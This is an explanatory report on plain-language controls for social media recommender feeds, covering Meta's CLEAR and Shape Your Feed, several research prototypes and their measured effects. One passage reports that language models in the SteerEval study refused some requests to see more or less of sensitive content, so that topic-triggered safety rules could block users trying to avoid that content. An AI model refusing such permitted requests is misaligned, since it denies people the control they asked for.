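People try to steer a recommender system by engaging with some items and avoiding others, partly because it gives them no direct way to say what they want. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in 2026 that the app's system learns from taps, viewing and shares, but "you don't really get to tell it what you want". Search Engine Land quotes him in a report on "Your Algorithm", a control that lets Instagram users edit a list of their interests. Several large platforms have added such controls since 2025, with the help of language models that can turn an ordinary sentence into input a ranking system can use.

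TikTok's tools, announced in 2025, are the closest to conventional settings. Users adjust how much they see of topics TikTok has defined, or enter keywords to filter out. Instagram's Your Algorithm also lets users add their own topics. It launched in December 2025 on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, and later expanded to the Explore page and the main feed. At the American launch, Meta, which owns Instagram and Threads, was still developing a "Dear Algo" command for Threads, according to Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign*. By March 2026, Meta's *User Control* listed "Dear Algo" as an available control.

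Facebook already let users edit a list of topics, and on 13 October 2026 it added typed requests. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can tell a chatbot what they want to see in the main feed and in Reels. Facebook also began asking follow-up questions after people press "Interested" or "Not interested". If people answer, this could clear up some of the ambiguity about why they pressed the button.

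### From a typed request to a video

Steerability is the degree to which a user's stated wish measurably changes what the system delivers. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tries to achieve it. The CLEAR system powers Your Algorithm and now runs on four parts of Instagram and Facebook.

Suppose someone who has never watched painting videos types a request for them. CLEAR reduces the text to a standard label, such as "Painting". It then checks the request against the same content rules it applies to interests it has inferred, and shows the user an error message if the request breaks one.

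CLEAR stores an accepted request separately from the interests it infers. An inferred interest can expire when the behaviour behind it fades, but a stated one stays until the user changes it, and later inferences cannot overwrite it. The same rules apply to a topic the user has removed.

An interest such as "painting" stays on the user's list permanently once added, but part of its effect is temporary. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period.

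Next, the system has to find some painting videos, because a ranking model can only reorder the items it receives. CLEAR has four ways of searching:

- It searches text for the label and for rephrasings suited to the user.
- It compares the label with videos by means of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar things close together.
- It starts from relevant items in the user's history and looks for videos that attract the same people.
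- It uses a generative model to suggest videos for that user and interest.

The user in this example has no history with painting, so the text and embedding searches supply the first videos. Those that pass a topic check join the ordinary candidates.

Many of the painting videos would be outranked at this point, since the recommender has little data suggesting that this user will watch them. CLEAR therefore temporarily raises their scores at an early and a late stage of ranking. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for videos that match a recent request, so they appear even if their scores are too low.

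Without a limit, these boosts could fill the feed with painting videos. CLEAR keeps a running count of the matching videos the user has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender picked without a boost. When the count is high, CLEAR promotes further matches less strongly. The count decays over time, and when it gets low enough, the system can look for more.

The user's reactions go into their ordinary viewing history. If they watch the painting videos, the recommender should begin to find more by itself. "Painting" stays on the list even if they skip every one, but the rest of the system still learns from the skips. When someone asks for lectures and then watches gossip, CLEAR keeps both of these conflicting signals.

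### How well the list describes people

Users can check which interests the system has already inferred about them before asking for something new. In a study by Guo and colleagues, 393 users rated a total of 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate.

Of the interests people rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, 29% were passing interests, and 21% were not interests of theirs.

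CLEAR normally requires at least three events in a user's history to support a guessed interest. This makes the list more precise, but it cannot solve the largest problem, which is that people also watch things they don't like. Someone who watched three street fights in horror still has three events that support an interest in them. An editable list lets that person correct the mistake directly. To correct it by changing what they watch, they would first have to guess what the system had inferred.

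The 88.5% figure covers only the interests users could see. CLEAR displays the top-ranked part of a longer list, so users cannot correct the lower-ranked entries. The recommender also relies on patterns that never appear as interests.

A list of interests can also be accurate but incomplete. In a separate test of the small language model that proposes interests, about 81% of its first ten suggestions were correct, but they covered only 29% of the interests on reference lists that users had checked and added to. Those lists evidently held far more than ten interests, so no ten suggestions could have covered them all. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did better over the whole profile, but in an earlier cost comparison it was about 216 times as expensive to run.

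### Whether requests change the feed

Meta measured how the system responded to stated interests on Instagram. Its measurements do not cover Facebook's new chatbot, which had launched less than two weeks before the paper's date.

| Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 79.6% | The share of a user's new interests that received at least one matching video later the same day, averaged over users who went on to view more than ten videos |
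| 82.6% | The share of eligible users with a stated interest for whom matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations |
| 87.2% | The share of sampled matches that an AI model, separate from the one used in the feed, judged to be on topic |

The first result uses a lenient standard, since one painting video in an evening of scrolling counts as a success. The feed's own scoring model also decides what matches. The third result suggests that about one in eight supposed matches is off topic. The AI judge used for that result is reasonably trustworthy, since versions of it agreed with human labels on 93% to 98% of 137 test pairs, which included unusually many difficult cases.

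None of the three numbers measures how much the request achieved, because a painting video might have turned up anyway. To measure this, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to the normal system or one of four versions with progressively more components removed. With every component removed, same-day delivery was 33.5 percentage points lower than in the normal system, which is the best evidence that the control works.

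The experiment also shows how easily users could overestimate the control. Even with every component removed, a substantial share of new interests, roughly 46% (79.6% minus 33.5 points), got a matching video on the same day. This estimate is rough because the experiment defined success a little more narrowly than the 79.6% figure does. If it is about right, more than half of the requests that seem to work on the first day would have seemed to work even if Instagram had ignored them.

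Searching for matching videos contributed 13.7 points of the total, reserved positions 11.1 and ranking boosts 8.7. The researchers removed the components in a fixed order, starting with the boosts. A different order could have produced different figures, because a boost has more effect when there are painting videos to promote. But a platform that only adjusted its ranking, without searching for new candidates, would probably have much less effect.

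Requests can also lapse without the user noticing. CLEAR used to stop looking for new videos once an interest reached a certain age. Replacing this cutoff with a rule that favours neglected interests led to an 8.3% relative increase in the share of active interests with a matching video that someone watched for at least three seconds.

Another experiment tested the limits on repetition. For six days, some users had a version that updated its counts in real time and adjusted how strongly it held back repeated topics. This version reduced Meta's measure of "flooding days" by 15.4% compared with one that updated its counts daily.

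### Asking for less

Removing a topic works differently. The standard filter drops videos in the same cluster as the unwanted topic, but similar videos outside the cluster can still get through. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues kept this filter and added a stronger demotion for anything similar to what the user had rejected.

| Time after the request | Fall in the share of rejected interests that reappeared |
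| --- | --- |
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

The benefit did not fade over four weeks, which is longer than the audits of "Not interested" followed their accounts. But these are relative reductions, and the paper does not give the starting rate. If half of all rejected interests had reappeared on the first day, an 11.8% reduction would lower that to about 44%, so most users whose unwanted topic was going to return would still have seen it.

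The test compares a stronger filter with the existing one, so it cannot show how much effect the existing filter has. It also records only whether a topic reappeared, not how many unwanted videos each person saw, so a drop from ten diet videos a day to one would not count as an improvement.

### What people did with the videos they asked for

People may not like the videos they ask for. Guo and colleagues compared how Instagram users who had stated their interests responded to videos that matched those interests and to other videos.

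| Matching videos compared with | Likes | Skips within three seconds | Viewing time per video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other recommended videos | 11.55%, against 9.90% | 1.6 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| Videos viewed through search | 1.9 times the rate | 8.4 percentage points lower | 26% higher |

People also pressed positive feedback controls 6.4 times for every negative press on matching videos, compared with about three times for other recommendations.

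This descriptive comparison between different videos can't establish that the extra likes reflect approval or that the shorter viewing time reflects disappointment. Videos that match stated interests might be shorter on average. Some likes may also be tactical, as in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment, since a person who has just asked for painting videos has a reason to like the first good one to get more like it.

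The requested videos did worse on viewing time than the ones the recommender chose. A company that wants to honour requests would therefore have a reason to weaken the controls if it tuned them to maximise viewing time, even if people valued being able to ask.

One way to measure satisfaction is to ask users directly. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) describes a survey in which Facebook asks randomly selected viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Meta uses the answers to improve its recommendations. A similar survey could compare users with and without working request controls some weeks after they made a request. This would measure satisfaction much better than counting delivered videos.

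### How much a request weighs

A requested item still has to compete with items the platform predicts the user will engage with. Xu and colleagues express this competition as a formula for Shape Your Feed, another system built at Meta.

Shape Your Feed accepts typed text, speech and taps. A language model turns these into a written profile of what the user wants more and less of, merging duplicates and resolving contradictions. When the profile gains a new interest, the system searches for suitable posts in the background. A smaller model then scores how well each candidate post fits the profile, giving negative scores to posts the user has asked to avoid.

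The system removes any post that scores below a set threshold. It ranks the rest by:

final score = α × match to request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The value of α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the request counts. Suppose a requested post has a match score of 0.9 and predicted engagement of 0.2, while an unrequested post has a match score of 0 and predicted engagement of 0.7.

| α | Requested post | Unrequested post | Which ranks higher |
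| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 | 0 + 0.49 = 0.49 | Unrequested |
| 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | 0 + 0.35 = 0.35 | Requested |

The order changes at an α of about 0.36. The user's words, and how well the system interprets them, are the same on either side of that value. The platform sets α, and Xu and colleagues do not publish the value they used. A user whose request has little effect cannot tell whether the system misinterpreted it, found nothing suitable or gave it a low weight.

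This design favors requests for less. A post that clearly matches something the user dislikes falls below the threshold, so the system removes it before applying α, even if its predicted engagement is high. A company could therefore strictly obey "no more diet videos" while giving "more painting" very little weight.

The result also depends on the match scores. The scoring model reached 98.85% accuracy in an offline test, but the paper's other figures imply that only about 3% of the posts in that test matched what the user wanted, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right about 97% of the time. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the model found about three quarters of the matching posts, and about a quarter of the posts it called matches did not match.

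That is still a large improvement on the platform's ordinary predictions, which barely differed between posts that fitted a user's stated wishes and posts that didn't. At the 90th percentile, the predicted chance that the user would press "Show less" was 20.8% for posts that fitted and 19.9% for posts that didn't.

### The live test

Xu and colleagues tested Shape Your Feed for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. Users chose from short feedback options that a language model wrote for each post, naming a subtopic or a style, alongside fixed options such as "spam". They picked the tailored options 76% of the time. The test did not include typed or spoken requests.

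Some users got only the new options, while others got the full system, which also changed their feeds in response. The table compares both with the normal feed.

| Change from the normal feed | New options only | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on the interface | 3.30% more | 2.90% more |
| Posts dismissed | no clear change | 1.70% fewer |
| Posts disliked | no clear change | 2.74% fewer |
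| Consumption of new interests | no clear change | 0.16% more |

Better options alone led people to click more but did not improve their feeds. This strengthens the case for the full system, because the appeal of new options cannot explain the drop in dislikes.

The drop is small, about 27 fewer dislikes for every 1,000. One likely reason is that the averages include everyone in the test, and most people rarely gave any feedback. Xu and colleagues call this the system's main limitation, since people who never use the controls mostly get the ordinary ranking. The effect on people who do use them could be considerably larger.

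### Requests that the models fail to follow

The Meta experiments mostly concern topics, which are among the easier things to ask for. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of requests in *SteerEval*, using films. They had a language model write a short profile of a person's taste from the films that person had watched. They then ranked 100 films, half of which had a particular feature, before and after adding a request for more or less of that feature to the profile.

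The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each request, the researchers measured how it changed the chance that a randomly chosen film with that genre or warning would rank above one without it. They also repeated the test with the genre or warning stated in each film's description.

| Request | Change with ordinary descriptions | Change when descriptions stated the feature |
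| --- | --- | --- |
| More of a genre | 11.0 points up | 16.6 points up |
| Less of a genre | 6.5 points down | 15.0 points down |
| More films with a content warning | 3.2 points up | 12.1 points up |
| Fewer films with a content warning | 1.7 points down | 17.2 points down |

The plain-language control did worst at avoiding upsetting content, which is one of the best reasons to want such a control. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies moved those films down by only about 0.1 points.

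The right-hand column suggests why. The model could follow the instruction when it had information about which films the instruction applied to, but a film's short description seldom mentions what happens to the dog. A feed has the same problem when a video's caption doesn't describe what happens in it, unless the platform analyses the video itself.

A ranking method that needs less computation compared the embedding of the user's profile with the embedding of each film's description. Adding a dislike of mysteries to the profile made it more similar to descriptions of mysteries, because both mentioned them. On average, asking for less of something moved it up by 4.7 points instead of down. CLEAR also uses embeddings to find videos, but it handles removed topics separately, which should help it avoid this problem.

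Models also refused some requests or badly misread them. Zhou and colleagues excluded 53 of 128 content warnings because this happened in more than a quarter of responses to requests for more or for less of the content. It was especially common with requests for more content involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics. Refusing to recommend more gore may be sensible, but a safety rule triggered by the topic alone could also block someone trying to avoid it.

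Wording made some difference. Firm instructions had more effect than mild ones, and rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because it removed statements that contradicted the request.

The ranking tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. A stronger model would know more about films, but a feed might not use it. Xu and colleagues also chose an 8-billion-parameter model, because a 70-billion-parameter version was too slow and needed too much memory to score posts while the user waited.

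Some reasonable requests fall outside the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues mention requests for more intellectually stimulating films, for fewer currently popular ones, or for no encouragement to watch more than two films a week. To meet the last request, the service would have to accept less viewing, not just rank films differently, and improving the model's understanding would not make a company agree to that.

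### What users still cannot ask for

Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) points out that people cannot use Instagram's control to request more posts from the accounts they follow. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) notes that many users still want a chronological feed of people they follow.

The way Instagram builds its main feed helps explain the gap. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, one AI system selects suggested posts, while posts from followed accounts and advertisements come from other systems. A request that reaches only the system for suggested posts cannot increase the number of posts from friends. This is a design choice, since Meta runs all of these systems and could pass the request on.

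Instagram lets people choose to see posts from accounts they follow, but not through Your Algorithm. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a "Following" view, which can show only posts from followed accounts, newest first, and a "Favorites" list of accounts whose posts get priority in the main feed. People have to know these options exist, and the "Following" view replaces the mixed feed rather than adjusting it.

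Meta's other controls cover several more wishes, although what is available varies by region and device.

| What someone might want | Where they can ask for it |
| --- | --- |
| More videos about painting | Your Algorithm |
| More from accounts they follow | The Following view or the Favorites list |
| No suggested posts that mention steak | A list of hidden words |
| No suggested posts for a while | A "snooze" that lasts 30 days |
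| Less political content in recommendations | A separate political content setting |
| Less weight on predicted engagement | Nothing in Meta's list |

Someone could type most of these wishes in one sentence, but the control accepts only some of them. Gujarat Samachar's *Instagram is set to launch ‘your algorithm ‘feature* (2026) reports that Instagram users will eventually also be able to prioritise particular people, moods and formats. That might help people like the participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops, who wanted some say over when they saw difficult material. CLEAR lets people add, promote and remove interests, but they can't use these actions to request "nothing heavy when I first open the app".

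In comments that appear in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Mosseri acknowledged that choosing whom to follow was a meaningful way for people to shape what they saw before feeds filled with suggested posts. A list of topics only partly replaces following, because a user who followed a cousin saw whatever the cousin posted, including things the user would never have thought to request.

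The same article predicts that people "won't use" the new control, though they may complain less because it exists. Mosseri has shown prototypes that would make the control easier to find, including a pull-down gesture in the main feed and a swipe-up prompt on Reels. These might raise the number of requests considerably, but they would not change α or let anyone ask Instagram for more posts from their friends.

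## Designs that help people say what they want

A plain-language control can act only on what the user thinks to write. In a feed-building experiment reported in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one person asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was. Another asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming any sports, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. The paper calls this problem the articulation gap. People know roughly what they want, but they leave out requirements that seem obvious to them and don't foresee what a loose description will let in.

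### An interview before the feed

Popowski and colleagues built a chatbot that interviews people about the feed they want, one question at a time. It starts with the feed's purpose, such as finding practical tips or winding down. It then asks about topics and their limits, since someone who wants science may love astronomy but be put off by human biology. Finally, it asks about qualities such as tone, including how sharp the jokes should be. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The chatbot turns the conversation into a detailed written description, which the person can correct.

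The posts came from Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers collect its public posts and build feeds from them. For each feed, a language model checked 10,000 posts for relevance, and another 10,000 if fewer than 100 were relevant. It then scored how well the relevant posts matched the description. The researchers separated these steps because a single score could rank a post highly for its tone even when the person had ruled out its topic.

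All 400 participants, recruited online in the United States, first described a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to produce a second description, either through the interview or by writing it themselves with a short list of things to consider. Each participant rated the top 20 posts from both feeds and said which feed they preferred.

| How people produced the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
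| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written list of things to consider | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People in the interview group liked 50% of the posts in their first feed and disliked 28%, compared with 56% and 22% in their second.

The other group's results suggest that a second attempt is not enough, even with good advice. Several people in that group could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The interview has a modest advantage, but nearly three in ten people preferred the feed based on their own unaided description.

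The interview's advantage may have come partly from the format of its output. People often wrote a sentence or two, while the chatbot produced a long description of what the ranking model should score high, middling or low. A further test could have a language model expand people's own sentences into that format without asking them anything. Popowski and colleagues also note that participants may have guessed which feed was which and favoured the one they had worked harder on.

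The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. Interviewed participants rated even the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Many adopted the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. If so, whoever writes the interviewer's prompts has some influence over what people ask for.

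More detail can also make a feed worse. One participant wanted Star Wars posts and got more of them from the description written unaided than from the one written with the interview's help. Suppose, for example, that 200 of the 20,000 posts are about Star Wars, and that the interview adds three independent requirements, each of which a quarter of posts meet. Only about three Star Wars posts would meet all three requirements, and other posts would fill the remaining 17 places in the top 20. An interviewer that could check how many posts match might warn the user before adding a third requirement.

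### Reacting to posts on the screen

People can also explain what they want by pointing to examples. *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo and colleagues, 2024) draws on interactive machine teaching, in which someone with no technical training teaches a model much as they would teach a person. The teacher picks examples, explains the idea they illustrate, then reviews the model's attempts and corrects them.

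To learn what people would want to teach a feed, the researchers asked 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter, six per platform, to think aloud about the value of posts in their own feeds. They recorded each reason as a feature of the post, such as its hashtags, and why that feature mattered, such as its connection to a fashion trend the person was following. A like conveys neither the feature nor why it matters. The researchers proposed five design principles and three feeds as ideas for later work.

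In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a working system on Bluesky with several ways to react. In a first study, seven people made feeds using filters and adjustable priorities for authors and keywords. One participant wanted to see less politics, but no keyword covered it, so they lowered the priority of certain authors.

For the second study, ten people tried three versions in one session of about 75 minutes. Each version added controls to the one before, while the ranking method stayed the same:

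- The simplest had buttons on each post for asking to see more or less like it.
- The middle version added keyword and author filters, typed requests, and a list of stored preferences that users could edit.
- The fullest version added clickable topics inside posts, numerical priorities, matching by meaning, explanations and a history of changes.

The buttons could not capture people's reasons. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred a dislike of art and design. The clickable topics helped, because someone looking at a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for less of one and more of the other. Matching by meaning helped when keywords removed too much. One participant excluded a dietary term and found their feed empty, then restored it by switching that rule to match by meaning.

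| Participants who agreed, out of ten | Simplest version | Middle version | Fullest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They could predict how the feed would change | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| They trusted the system's interpretation | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls interfered with reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Goyal and colleagues say trust dipped because the middle version showed people their rules but not what the rules did. This explanation fits the interviews, but the dip amounts to two or three people, and everyone used the simplest version first.

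Four participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding than a fuller one, largely because they had to deal with the simpler version's mistakes. When all the controls were available, nine people used the buttons on posts and only four typed a request.

### Questions while scrolling

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users name topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension refines these preferences by asking about videos as they appear. If someone wants "scientific fun facts" and a video about human culture appears, the extension might ask whether it counts. If the same person dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension suggests a preference for avoiding such clips.

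Compass also acts on these preferences. It removes videos that match a topic the user wants to avoid. When a wanted topic falls below 6% of the feed over 48 hours, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them to influence YouTube's recommendations. If that isn't enough, it inserts videos directly into the feed. In effect, Compass automates what many users already do by hand, but it also adds likes to YouTube's records that no person gave.

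Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, mostly young adults. Eight used the full version, and seven used a version with the same kinds of preferences but no questions in the feed. The second group had to open a settings page to revise a preference or to restart the steering after its first run.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
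| Share of the feed matching topics they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on those topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the settings page made one refinement in total. One person forgot the system existed, even though the researchers were paying participants to test it. The difference is so large that, even with so few people, it is strong evidence that the location of a control matters.

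The cause of the improvement in the feeds is less clear. Compass ran about 22 rounds of background steering per person, compared with six in the other group, and inserted 107 videos in total. It may have improved the feeds mainly by steering them more, whether or not people reflected on what they wanted. The settings-page feeds improved faster from session to session, by about six percentage points, so a longer study might have found a smaller gap. Compass did not clearly change how much people saw of topics they wanted to avoid.

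### Summaries that people can edit

Correcting a description is often easier than writing one. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed that recommenders rely entirely on short written summaries of people's tastes. In its example, the system writes that someone likes science fiction, films about prison and dramas about unique personalities. The person keeps the dramas and deletes the rest.

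Language models have since made such summaries practical. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a system that writes them from the images, sound or video of items a person has chosen. In tests on music, shopping and films, the system did not significantly reduce the performance of several popular recommenders. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform about labels that a model had written for clusters of videos they had watched. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. Some people evidently found the label accurate but did not much want more on the topic, as with many of the interests that Instagram users rejected in Guo and colleagues' study.

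A written profile that feels right to the user may still do little to improve their recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well the recommendations based on it performed. Asking people whether a profile describes them is therefore a poor substitute for checking how editing it changes their feed.

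Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, considered controls over the data behind such summaries. They showed 19 people a clickable mock-up of TikTok. It had sliders for choosing how much each kind of data should count, from search history to friends' activity, and whether recent or older behaviour should matter more. A "data diary" listed how the user's actions had changed the feed.

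Participants rated the mock-up 4.6 out of 5 for transparency and 4.5 for control, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for the recommenders they normally used. But the mock-up's sliders weren't connected to a recommender, so participants were comparing how they expected the sliders to work with years of experience of real platforms. The ratings show that participants wanted these controls, but cannot show that the controls would work.

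### Making requests cheap to apply

Having a language model read thousands of posts for each person is slow and expensive. Popowski and colleagues' system took up to five minutes to build a feed from at most 20,000 posts, and a large platform may hold billions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, found a way to do most of the expensive work in advance. Their method adds one term to the usual ranking score:

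score = usual score + w × match to request

The weight w determines how much the request counts. To estimate how well an item matches the request, the system turns both into embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLEAR also uses to find videos. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a request for films with bad weather might become (0.8, 0.1), a storm film (0.9, 0.2) and a romance (0.1, 0.9).

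storm film: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

romance: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.17

Carroll and colleagues trained the system to produce useful numbers, using 220,000 judgements by a large language model of how well sample films fit simulated requests. The trained system can calculate every film's list of numbers before anyone makes a request. With a million films, a new request then takes one run of the model and some simple arithmetic, instead of a million separate judgements. This makes it practical to search the whole catalogue, which a system that only reorders an existing feed cannot do.

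Carroll and colleagues tried the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and eight minutes using the same filters plus typed requests. The order varied.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
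| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The difference in effort was not statistically significant. The paper also reports that requests did not reduce engagement, which it measured by how often people pressed "Interested" on a film. They did so for 16% of films with requests and 14% without, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall. Pressing "Interested" is also weak evidence of watching time, which a video platform would care about more.

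The researchers ranked the films by match and by predicted engagement, then combined the two rankings using a weight, w, of 0.995. This apparently made one place in the match ranking worth 199 places in the engagement ranking. A commercial platform would probably choose a much lower weight, and users might then feel less in control.

### Four principles and the evidence for them

These studies support four principles for designing controls, though to very different degrees.

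| Principle | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show what the system has inferred | Written interest labels, or Pilot's list of stored preferences | People recognised most labels, and five of Pilot's ten users edited the list to repair problems |
| Confirm what an edit changed | Pilot's figures for how each rule affected the feed | Ten people compared versions with and without the figures, but the versions differed in other ways too |
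| Let people undo it | Pilot's history of earlier settings | Only one participant used the history, though others deleted or changed rules |
| State how long it lasts | Automatic expiry of temporary preferences, which Goyal and colleagues suggest | None of these studies tested it |

The second principle may matter most, because people usually noticed problems by reading the feed and then had to work out which of their actions had caused them. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study saw that a filter had matched no posts and said they would otherwise have kept adding filters. Most participants liked a summary of how their rules affected the whole feed, but did not want numbers beside every post. The confirmation has to report a real effect, because people can be satisfied even with a control that does nothing.

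Showing people what a system knows about them can backfire if they can't change it. Five of Wu and colleagues' 19 participants felt watched when they saw the data diary, and five criticised it for giving them no way to act on the records. This is a reason to introduce the first and third principles together.

The lack of evidence on how long a user's request should apply is a serious gap. Wu and colleagues' slider for recent and older behaviour was popular, but it sets how much last month's viewing counts and doesn't determine whether a request made then still applies.

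### Whether people would use these controls

Most people leave default settings alone. Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users ever build a custom feed on platforms that allow it, and nearly everyone in the studies above was a paid volunteer. Barua and colleagues propose bringing the controls to users, as Compass does with its questions. That seems right, but platforms must be willing to interrupt people who are happily watching videos.

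Controls can still help the minority who use them, such as people who need to avoid a distressing topic. They do much less for everyone else, who will get whatever default the company chooses. Five participants in Wu and colleagues' study thought designers and regulators, rather than users, should take the lead.

Steering a feed also takes work, even with good tools. Five of Goyal and colleagues' ten participants said that managing a feed did not fit their reasons for opening one. The work can grow over time because quick reactions leave behind rules that are too broad, out of date or in conflict. Goyal and colleagues call this "preference debt". One participant expected to spoil the feed by pressing buttons while reading, then return to the list of rules every couple of days to repair it.

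How much work people will accept seems to depend on what the feed is for. One participant would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but little into one about food or travel. People found the interview that Popowski and colleagues tested slightly less frustrating than writing a description, and no more mentally demanding. An occasional conversation may therefore suit people who would never maintain a list of rules, though nobody in that study had to keep using the feed afterwards.

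### Whether people mean what they ask for

When people ask for one thing and watch another, a company could argue that their behaviour is the better guide because their requests describe who they would like to be.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), by contrast, reports that people predicted their own film ratings better than a recommender did. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, asked its members to guess how they would rate particular films. The study compared these guesses, and the site's own predictions, with ratings the members entered later. But members could later rate only films they had gone on to watch, and some may have remembered their guesses. People who know they would enjoy a film also may not choose it when they are tired in the evening.

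In the Compass study, people did watch what they had asked for. Requested topics made up 49% of their feeds but 59% of their watching time. Many of the requests were hardly aspirational, though, such as those for the sitcom "Malcolm in the Middle", New York restaurants and the Champions League. A better test of the objection would follow people who ask for something they find worthwhile but have rarely watched.

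### Whether requests narrow the feed

A feed that follows instructions closely can become dull. Some of Popowski and colleagues' participants found the interview feed "extremely repetitive", and one of Goyal and colleagues' participants marked a handful of food posts as preferred and then saw little but food. Popowski and colleagues also warn that people could shut out news entirely, or see only misinformation that suits them.

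The evidence does not show that this always happens. Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between their two groups' feeds, although 15 people are too few to rule out a difference. On Letterboxd, typed requests led people to less familiar films. They had already seen 5% of the recommended films, compared with 15% when they used filters alone.

Many people want variety but have no way to ask for it. Six of Goyal and colleagues' ten participants wanted more variety, balance or novelty, and one wanted about 10% of the algorithm to be "not really listening to me". None of the three versions in the study could do this. Carroll and colleagues and Popowski and colleagues report the same limitation in their systems.

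The systems that choose posts score each one separately, so unfamiliar posts can fill the feed if they score high and may never appear if they score low. To make one post in ten unfamiliar, the system has to count what it has already selected. Meta's system for Instagram keeps such counts to limit repetition, so the technique is available.

Wu and colleagues' mock-up had a slider for mixing in random videos, and seven of the 19 participants chose it as their favourite feature. Participants were more hesitant about another slider, "Disruption", which would deliberately bring in opposing views, and some suggested giving it a friendlier name.

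### Feeds built by other people

Bluesky users can adopt feeds that other people have made. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let people build feeds without running their own software, and Popowski and colleagues report that tens of thousands of feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. One person's work can serve many others, which partly answers the objections about defaults and work. The person who makes a feed also doesn't have to care how long people spend watching.

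Adopting a feed means trusting its maker, who may not explain how it works either. But a dissatisfied user can switch feeds without leaving the network or losing contact with friends. Barua and colleagues point out that feeds built from scratch also lose what a platform's recommender has learned from large amounts of behaviour.

Popowski and colleagues warn that when posts are openly accessible, someone could build a public feed that gathers posts by vulnerable people with small audiences and exposes them to harassment. They suggest a privacy setting that would let anyone read an account's posts but prevent software from collecting them in bulk.

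Outsiders who design tools for a closed platform have to work around the company's software. Compass, a browser extension, can remove a video before it appears only because YouTube sends the browser a readable list of upcoming videos. The extension runs only on desktop computers, although most people watch short videos on their phones, and a change to YouTube's code could stop it from working.

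## What ordinary users can contribute to the oversight of AI

A user who clears diet videos from their own feed helps only themselves. To help others who are shown these videos, they would have to report the problem or share records that could let someone else find it.

| Role | Example | What one person can achieve | What it takes from others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting one's own system | Pressing "Not interested" on diet videos | A better feed for that person | A control that works |
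| Reporting a fault that affects others | Posting that an app crops Black people out of photos | A suspicion worth testing | Someone able to test it, and a company that responds |
| Supplying data | Donating a TikTok viewing history | Very little until someone combines it with other people's | Researchers who know what to look for |

### From a cropped photo to a company's own test

Researchers call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when users detect, try to understand and question harmful behaviour in a system they use daily. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons why experts may miss such behaviour: they may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise it, or it may arise only when people use the system in ways the experts didn't anticipate.

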